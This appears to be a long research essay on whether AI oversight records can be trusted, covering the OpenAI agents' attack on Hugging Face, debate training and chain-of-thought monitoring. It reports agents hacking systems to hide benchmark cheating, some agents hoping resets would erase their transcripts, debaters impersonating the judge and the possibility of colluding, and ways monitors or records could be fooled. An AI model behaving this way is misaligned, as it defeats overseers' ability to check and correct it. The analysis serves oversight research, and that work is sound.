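The second incident came closer to the records. In May, attackers were probing METR's public systems while its transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR had also accidentally put some sensitive model data in the viewer's database. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had probed the same part of the viewer in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

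The flaw gave read-only access, so an attacker could not have used it to alter a transcript. Both incidents are evidence that outsiders try to get into organisations that hold evaluation records, but not that anyone has corrupted those records.

Documented cases of outsiders falsifying what overseers see come from outside AI. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the security analyst Ralph Langner, describes how it replayed earlier, normal sensor readings during the attack, so the plant's operators saw nothing wrong on their screens. The attackers wanted to keep the sabotage going for as long as possible. Someone who had taken control of an AI agent would have the same reason to falsify its log, but the METR incidents did not go nearly that far.

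### Operators and what they disclose

An operator already holds the records, so it could alter them without breaking into anything. It also chooses which ones to release and often decides what outsiders may publish about them. It may want to avoid liability or embarrassment, but it can also have legitimate reasons to withhold material, such as protecting trade secrets or customers' data. None of the 2026 investigations found that an AI developer had forged a record, but they do show how much an operator's choices can affect what outsiders learn.

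The Hugging Face investigation is the best-documented example. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

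OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, including some from the first set. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set in bad faith, and it invited the investigators back twice. But if they had stopped after the first visit, they would have drawn their conclusions from a sample selected by the company under investigation.

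OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgement calls in drafting were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their findings.

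OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's account is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91. The two are not independent confirmation of each other, because both rely on OpenAI's data and the outside investigation partly informed OpenAI's report.

METR has since asked for wider access in future investigations, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators spoke to nine researchers at OpenAI in some depth but could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

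Anthropic had even more control over one outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have known.

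Operators can also disclose breaches late. Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they occurred, as Smalley and Greig report, and OpenAI apologised for not doing more to notify them promptly once it knew. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a Reuters article containing a more serious allegation, in which four unnamed people say that efforts to widen an OpenAI investigation met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson called the claim about its legal team false. Willison thinks a cover-up would have made no sense because the evidence was already public on dozens of websites.

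On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. By late August the explanation was that they had done so mainly to learn how to hide their cheating from the scorer. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes this as the latest change of story, but the change doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was dishonest. Wijk and colleagues explain it more simply, saying that OpenAI was still investigating and its understanding changed along with theirs.

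### Honest recording errors

Many records are wrong even though no one tried to deceive. Dai and colleagues, for example, found a harness that left out tool calls, and there are several more examples in the Hugging Face investigation. Its transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. An unknown fraction of the transcripts also appear to end early.

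Reading the transcripts also introduced errors. They were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it.

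The most common fault was missing activity, which affected most of the transcripts. One cause was that the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped the most recent part of the record. To measure how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls.

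Some agents had hoped such resets would remove parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found no evidence that any succeeded. A reader with only the transcript could not have told a deliberate gap from an accidental one.

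## Debate: the transcript, the verdict and the reward

A false record can do more lasting damage in debate than in an audit, because the verdict on a transcript becomes the reward that trains the debaters. An auditor who finds an error can withdraw the report, but a model trained on a false record has already changed. Researchers studying debate have concentrated on the danger that a judge reads a true transcript and still picks the wrong winner. They have written much less about false transcripts, although the paper that introduced the method raised the possibility.

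### From question to weight update

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The training program converts the verdict into a reward and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that winning statements become more likely. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm.

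The debaters follow a single line of argument, so the judge can settle questions too large to check directly. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. Alice answers 25, with 15 up to 50 and 10 above it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to ranges that nobody could count.

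This only works if every earlier statement stays as the debater made it. If someone changed the stored 25 to 26, Alice would be committed to 11 primes in the upper half, which has only 10. However she divided that half, her count for at least one part would be too high, and she would lose despite being honest. Alice could protest, but the judge would have only the transcript to go by.

Each step of the game relies on a record from the step before:

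| Step | Record it produces | What the next step takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters argue | Transcript | Every statement is there, unchanged and under the right name |
| The debaters reveal evidence | Excerpts, documents or tool outputs | The excerpt matches its source, and the source is genuine |
| The judge decides | Verdict | The stored verdict is the one the judge gave |
| The training program scores the debaters | Reward | The reward follows from the verdict and goes to the right debater |

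Irving and colleagues expected human judges to be too slow and expensive for most debates, and proposed training a model to predict their verdicts. Recent experiments use a language model as the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe the judge's input as a prompt that software builds from some or all of the transcript. The record that the verdict depends on therefore includes this prompt. Wells, Velja and colleagues assume that the judge is not adversarial and that developers take care to align it.

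The developer may not need the debate after training. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Its users would therefore never see the transcripts used to train it.

### Evidence the judge cannot check

Some questions involve more material than a judge can read, such as a huge image or the whole internet. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, but state that "[d]ebate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". In their example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

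The condition matters more as the debate narrows. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI proposing a large change to a program while another looks for faults. The two AIs argue about one function, then about one call to a software library, and finally about which version of the library the live system uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code. But the verdict now depends on that one fact, so the wrong debater wins if the screen shows the wrong version.

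Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a partial safeguard into their experiment. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. When they quoted it, a separate tool checked the quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. With debate, model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that certified quotations like these give the judge some ground truth.

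The tool can show that a quotation matches the stored story, but the judge still has to trust the story, the tool and the marks the tool adds. Trusting them was reasonable here because the researchers supplied all three. It is harder to justify for an agent's tool outputs, because the harness often holds the only copy against which a quotation could be checked.

*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of agents that discuss web pages before another model decides what advice to give. The discussion is used to combine answers, and no model is trained on the verdict. The paper explicitly assumes that an attacker can influence the discussion but cannot alter the pages after the system retrieves them. The researchers kept the question and the pages the same and varied how many agents backed the unsafe advice, which of them had a senior title and how confidently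 they wrote. The share of cases in which the final model adopted the unsafe advice rose from 0% to as much as 100%. Genuine evidence is not enough to protect a verdict, and if titles can sway a judge this much, a transcript that attaches the wrong names or titles to statements could do so too.

### Could the opponent report a hack?

Irving and colleagues consider what would happen if a strong, misaligned Alice hacked the debate environment, the software that runs the game. Both sides could then win forever, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. They reply that Bob could win by pointing out what Alice is trying to do.

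Irving and colleagues are not fully satisfied with this reply. Debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if it can correct a sudden, large departure from honesty. If only the first protects it, one serious departure could make the whole arrangement fail. They call this an "uneasy dichotomy" and leave it unresolved.

The reply works only if Bob notices the hack, has a reason to report it and gets the report to the judge unaltered. Bob might notice an attempt that appears in Alice's statements. But in recent training experiments each debater's reasoning is hidden from the other, so if Alice plans the hack in her reasoning and carries it out through the software, it might never appear in anything Bob reads. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's earlier internal activity, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to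 discover, though not necessarily to refute. That would help Bob notice the hack, provided it had not changed the copy he received.

Bob's incentive to report Alice's attempt, which Irving and colleagues rely on, is strong before the hack succeeds and disappears afterwards. Suppose the debaters divide a reward of 1, and Bob expects to receive 0.25. If reporting the attempt wins the debate, his reward rises to 1. Once the hack has succeeded, both debaters receive 1 whatever they say, so Bob gains nothing by reporting it and would lose future rewards if the developers repaired the software.

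Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that systems that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and to train them in a way that discourages collusion. This is reasonable for early training, but it assumes that the rewards used to discourage collusion are genuine.

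Getting the report to the judge is the hardest condition to meet. Under the protocol, Bob can warn the judge only by making a statement in the transcript. The software that Alice has hacked would store the warning, build the judge's prompt and pass on the verdict. It could drop the warning at either of the first two stages or replace the verdict at the third, and the judge would have no sign of the change.

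The reply therefore works best against an attempted hack that Bob can see while the software still runs correctly, and offers very little against a hack that has already succeeded. Irving and colleagues expect developers to need other safety methods alongside debate, and warn that training could be unsafe even if the fully trained model would be aligned.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's example, an AI company has an agent do AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main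 worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

The argument has four key claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

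The second claim needs a form of debate in which a dishonest debater cannot win by being obscure. In earlier versions, Alice could break an easy question into parts so difficult that Bob could not find the flaw, even if both knew there was one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to prevent this. Alice divides the argument into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's low estimates are wrong, and Bob wins.

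Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with effort comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can also win, but only if tiny changes in the probabilities would not change her argument's conclusion. (An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly.) In the proofs, a verifier computes the payoff from all the messages the debaters sent, so the guarantees apply to a debate in which those messages arrive as sent.

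Buhl and colleagues also need what they call a "(mostly) trusted reward signal". If the reward is accurate, a developer only has to prove that the model isn't passing up much reward, not that it is free of hidden schemes. Their discussion of the signal is mostly about whether people judge well and whether a model can imitate their judgement. They also consider that the imitating model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. But even if the judge is accurate, the reward can be wrong if something changes the verdict before it reaches the training program.

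Buhl and colleagues cover that danger mainly by assuming "sufficient security in the environment implementation", and they list several doubts about this assumption. The system might interfere with the resets. The company might not follow the deployment procedure, so they suggest regular checks by outsiders. A footnote adds that a developer may need evidence that the agent will not tamper with the procedure, for example by disabling the continuing training. This condition deserves more than a footnote, because the third claim depends entirely on the training continuing. They also say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and that they don't know how to guarantee that a model explores all the strategies that would earn high reward.

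### The error bound in small numbers

The fourth claim rests on a calculation. Let *n* be the number of actions in one run and *Z* the smallest number of bad actions that could cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume that each one does as much damage as possible. The expected number of bad actions, *n* × ε, must be well below *Z*.

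If an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.002, the expected number of bad actions is two. If sabotage takes ten, and the errors are independent, a run would contain enough of them only about once in 22,000 runs. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could take ten bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, and still average two. The developer therefore needs a limit that holds within each run, or good evidence about how much the error rate varies. Resets between runs also matter, because the expected total after five runs is ten, which would be enough for sabotage if the agent could carry its work from one run to the next.

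The setting has to be one in which a few mistakes do little harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Buhl and colleagues would retrain the agent at intervals but have debaters evaluate every action. The reason becomes clear if some actions are missing from the record. If *u* actions are missing, the error limit covers only the other *n* − *u*, and all the missing ones could be bad. The expected number of bad actions could then be as high as

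ε(*n* − *u*) + *u*.

If ten of the 1,000 actions are missing, this comes to 0.002 × 990 + 10, or almost 12, which is more than the ten that sabotage requires. An action with a false record has the same effect as a missing one, because the debaters evaluate something that did not happen. One per cent is not a pessimistic figure, since the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation omitted almost a tenth of the agents' activity on their message board.

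False records can also raise ε itself. If a bad action looks good in the record, the training program rewards it and makes it more likely next time. (Formal work on corrupted rewards examines when a system can still learn well despite this.)

The agent is allowed to use the data centre's resources in any way, so it must not be able to interfere with whatever records its actions. Buhl and colleagues leave open what should count as an "action", and until a developer settles that, nobody can say whether the record is complete.

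The proposal also has a separate version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This should catch many false conclusions. But if the agent faked the experimental data, the checkers would need the original results to find out, and those come from the same data centre.

### What recent experiments tested

Recent experiments mostly test how well judges do with an intact transcript. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude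 Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who explained their decisions sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small. If that pattern holds, false evidence would be especially harmful because it would mislead the judges who are otherwise most accurate.

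*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The researchers examined whether debate could prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task well. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but withheld the answers from debate training and used them only to measure accuracy.

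One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique with a limit of between 50 and 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times and stayed fixed during training. Alice's reward was the share of votes for Alice, and Bob received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for Alice gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one model with the same judge but no Bob, and another on the correct answers.

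| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their statistics overstate how certain it is. They put more weight on the finding that accuracy held up after its peak with debate, whereas with the judge alone it fell even as rewards kept rising. This matters for tasks without known answers, where a developer could not tell when to stop training.

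The model, as Alice, fooled the lone judge by learning to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, approving the solution. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one published example, Alice writes remarks as Bob and the judge calling a wrong answer sound, and the real judge accepts it. The judge's instructions stated that Bob would not appear in the transcript. The software had correctly stored every word as Alice's, so the record was authentic, but the judge accepted Alice's account of what the others thought.

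Debate largely removed this behaviour from Alice's solutions. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. The judge often believed him even though it could see the solution. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues built could have marked those quotations as unverified. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable.

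Without the word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. Wells and colleagues found a similar problem in a smaller experiment, where the critic's harsh, baseless objections led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions, even as the solutions improved.

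In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but improving the critic along with the proposer added little. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

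Kenton and colleagues assumed that the judge received each visible statement as the model wrote it, that the software kept the hidden reasoning separate, and that the eight votes and the resulting reward reached the training program intact. These assumptions were fair because the players wrote only text and had no tools that could reach the software. For the same reason, the study provides no evidence of how debate would perform if a player could change the transcript or the reward.

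That question becomes pressing when the debaters are agents that can run code. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a coding agent that exploits a flaw in its environment to rewrite the tests that grade its work, and they hope that debate could catch this. Bob could make the accusation, but winning with it would require a copy of the original tests, or a record of the change, that the coding agent could not also rewrite.

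## Chain-of-thought monitoring: from the model's output to the monitor

Overseers value a model's chain of thought because, unlike a debater's argument, it isn't written to convince a judge. Developers mostly reward the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training would discourage in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. But the text can change or disappear before it reaches a monitor, and the main commercial providers generally withhold the original from their customers.

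### The case for reading the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, gives two reasons why monitoring can work, one of which it calls necessity. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed series of layers each time they produce a word or part of a word. A model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it out and reading it in again. Reasoning that takes enough steps in sequence therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read it by default, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do.

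The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out reasoning they don't strictly need. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. A monitor can catch such cases, but a model that can reason without text can also leave out the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

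The case from necessity holds only if models keep reasoning in natural language and the most dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks do require it, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they treat the general question as open. They also list developments that could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor:

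- Heavier training on outcomes alone could let the wording drift away from readable English.
- Developers could train the reasoning directly, for example to be short or inoffensive.
- Training the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning too, since many of the same weights produce both.
- New architectures could reason in internal numbers and write nothing down.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a developer who wanted to base a safety case on monitoring would also have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought.

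These conditions are getting harder to meet. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. If that pattern continues, ordinary progress could unintentionally weaken the case from necessity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers some evidence that developers can counteract this. It reports that training models specifically to be monitorable improved monitoring across several settings, though it remains unclear how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion.

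### Five stages from computation to monitor

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent uses a model that the firm rents from a commercial provider. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider sends the harness some version of its reasoning. Something different has to hold at each stage between the model's computation and the monitor's reading:

| Stage | What has to be true | Who vouches for it |
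|---|---|---|
| The model computes an answer and writes its reasoning | The text reflects the computation (faithfulness) | Nobody for a particular run; researchers can only test samples |
| The provider's software captures the text | This model wrote this text in this run (authenticity) | The provider |
| The provider and the harness store their copies | Nobody has changed the text or removed any of it (integrity and completeness) | The provider for its copy, the wholesaler for the other |
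| The provider delivers a raw, summarised or encrypted version | The version keeps what the monitor needs | The provider |
| The monitor reads it | The monitor can detect misbehaviour from it (monitorability) | Whoever tested the monitor on cases with known answers |

If the wholesaler ran an openly available model on its own computers, it would have the raw text and would take the provider's place in the table. The order can also change, because a monitor can read the reasoning as the model produces it. Korbak and colleagues have in mind an automated monitor that can block a suspicious response or replace it with a safer action. Such a monitor does not need a stored copy, but an auditor who arrives a month later does.

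Suppose the model's reasoning faithfully stated that the supplier's angry message had determined its answer. A summary could leave that sentence out, the harness could fail to save it, or an employee could delete it before exporting the file. The monitor would then read only about the database search, just as it would if the model had never mentioned the message. The text alone would not show whether the problem was an unfaithful model, which calls for training or research, or a missing sentence, which calls for better record-keeping.

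### Authentic reasoning that misleads

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, it can still omit something important that influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On difficult medical diagnoses that required a chain of thought, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. This result is harder for a defender of monitoring to dismiss than earlier demonstrations of such failures, which used tasks the models could do without writing anything.

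Ordinary reasoning is difficult to check line by line because natural language has no mechanical test of whether a step is right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this difficulty by using invented arithmetic word problems with a fixed format, so a program can check every line against the quantities that step should use. They trained small language models from scratch on only valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

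| Operations in the problem | Correct answers (of 4,096) | Correct answers with invalid reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, a reader could not find the error in just over half of the invalid solutions from the solution alone. In one of the paper's examples, a manatee's organs are its salivary glands and its ileum, and the number of salivary glands happens to equal the number of manatees in a salt marsh. A solution that mistakenly uses the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands still gets the right total, and a reader would need the original problem to notice. A monitor of a real agent likewise needs an authentic copy of the task as well as the reasoning.

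Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions. When they scrambled the opening 30% of the sentences until they were unreadable, the models still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models that wrote no steps. Text can therefore help a model compute even when nobody can follow it, as Korbak and colleagues had allowed. Other models learned to write steps from unrelated problems. They correctly answered 82% of problems in the familiar range, compared with 88% for models that wrote no steps, so the unrelated steps apparently did not help.

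These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly to frontier systems. The study also didn't measure faithfulness, since an invalid solution may still reflect what the model computed. But the reasoning became less reliable simply because the problems were longer than those in training, even though every record was authentic and the models had no incentive to conceal anything. A developer who has checked a model's reasoning on familiar tasks should not assume it is equally sound on harder ones.

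### What customers receive

According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting gives customers the raw reasoning. They can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. *Beyond Training*, which used documentation from May 2026, lists raw reasoning as one of Anthropic's options, but the current guide rules this out. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna describes opening the session logs on his computer and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning. He adds that getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

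OpenAI also provides summaries only when customers ask for them, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for GPT-5.5. Customers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request. Google offers summaries on request, according to its Japanese-language guide, *Gemini が考えています*. It also returns encrypted "thought signatures". *Beyond Training* notes that Google displays full reasoning in one of its consoles, but not through the interface that customers' software uses.

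The providers have defensible reasons for keeping the reasoning from users. Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's output, and points out that reasoning can contain private information. Korbak and colleagues argue that users who could see the reasoning could report problems, but that developers would also come under pressure to train it to look safe, which could make it less informative for oversight. They therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it.

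A customer cannot compare a summary of the model's reasoning with the original. The number of reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) gives a rough idea of how much the summary leaves out. In an example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. But the provider also supplies this count, and it doesn't show what the reasoning contained. Outside investigators sometimes get more, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI agreed to hand over the raw text.

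A summary can also mix different kinds of writing. Some recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a customer asks for summaries, these updates look the same as summarised reasoning. An auditor could easily give them too much weight, since much of the value of a chain of thought comes from the model not writing it for an audience.

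Customers' software can lose reasoning by accident. Anthropic sometimes redacts part of the reasoning for safety and returns encrypted blocks under a separate label. It warns that programs looking only for the usual label will silently drop these blocks.

Conversely, a stored conversation can contain reasoning that the model never saw. If a customer switches to a model that cannot read the earlier model's reasoning, Anthropic's servers remove that reasoning before the new model answers. Google Cloud does the same with reasoning from incompatible models and reports no error. An auditor who assumed that the model saw everything in the file could misjudge why it acted as it did. Anthropic's responses list the reasoning that its servers dropped, so an operator who wants an accurate record should save that list.

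### What the signatures prove

Anthropic calls the encrypted copy of the reasoning a signature. When a customer sends it back, Anthropic's servers use it to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. For recent models, the servers also check that the instructions, tools and earlier messages have not changed, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. If any of these have changed, the servers either reject the request or remove the affected reasoning, depending on the customer's setting.

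This is a real integrity check, but only Anthropic can perform it. Anthropic's guide mentions no public key that an outsider could use to verify the signature, and it tells customers not to try to interpret the field. *Beyond Training* describes the arrangement as authenticated by the provider and distinguishes it from a stronger kind that a third party could verify. No provider in its survey offered the stronger kind.

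An auditor would learn little by sending a stored conversation back to Anthropic's servers to see whether they accept it. Reasoning from Fable 5.2 and several other models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so the auditor would need the operator's cooperation. Acceptance would show that the encrypted copy is genuine, but the auditor can't read that copy. If the readable field was originally empty, the servers ignore any text added to it later, so the file could contain invented reasoning beside a genuine signature. Acceptance also wouldn't show that the file is complete, because customers may leave out reasoning from earlier turns in some circumstances.

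Rejection does not prove tampering either. In January 2026 a fault caused Anthropic's servers to reject genuine reasoning that customers had moved between cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026).

Google's signatures have similar limits. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 models reject a request if a required signature is missing after a tool call. Google makes an exception for conversations that began on other models, so an accepted request doesn't prove that every tool call in it came from Gemini. OpenAI's guide describes encryption but no signature. Some forms of encryption reveal changes to the text as well as hiding it, but the guide doesn't specify whether OpenAI's does.

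None of the three companies presents these features as tools for auditors. Google's is meant to let a model resume its reasoning after a tool call. Anthropic says in a support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, that it tied reasoning to its original conversation to make distillation harder. A signature meant for auditors would have to cover the text they read, and they would need to be able to verify it without the provider's help. Even then, it would show only that the model wrote the text, not that the text faithfully reflected the model's reasoning.

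### What the monitor can do with the text

Li and colleagues argue that researchers often treat evidence for one property of a chain of thought as evidence for another. They separate four:

- *Visibility* means that an observer can see some version of the reasoning.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* is their term for faithfulness.
- *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour.
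- *Behavioral monitorability* means that a particular monitor detects the behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases it has not seen before.

In a study of security reasoning, Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B look for vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code. They identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with spotting a vulnerability, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning step in the text played some part in the computation.

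They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted an explanation of how a stray character would make a program overrun its memory, although the functions involved all stop at that character. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original grades much more often, so the jury had enough information to do better.

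The study of authority hints produced the reverse result. Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the hint. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as swayed or not. But the monitor had the answer key, and every swayed answer was wrong while every other answer was right, so it could have scored 22 out of 22 without reading the reasoning. Most of the reasoning (73%) mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate where the hint acted inside the model all failed. Li and colleagues note that this failure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

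Both studies are small, and a stronger monitor might well have graded the security analyses better. Even so, they show that a monitor can fail when the reasoning is faithful and can succeed when it is unfaithful or not even useful.

To keep such claims apart, Li and colleagues propose a "licensing statement" that names the property claimed and the version of the reasoning examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Based on their results, a university auditing an AI tutor could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

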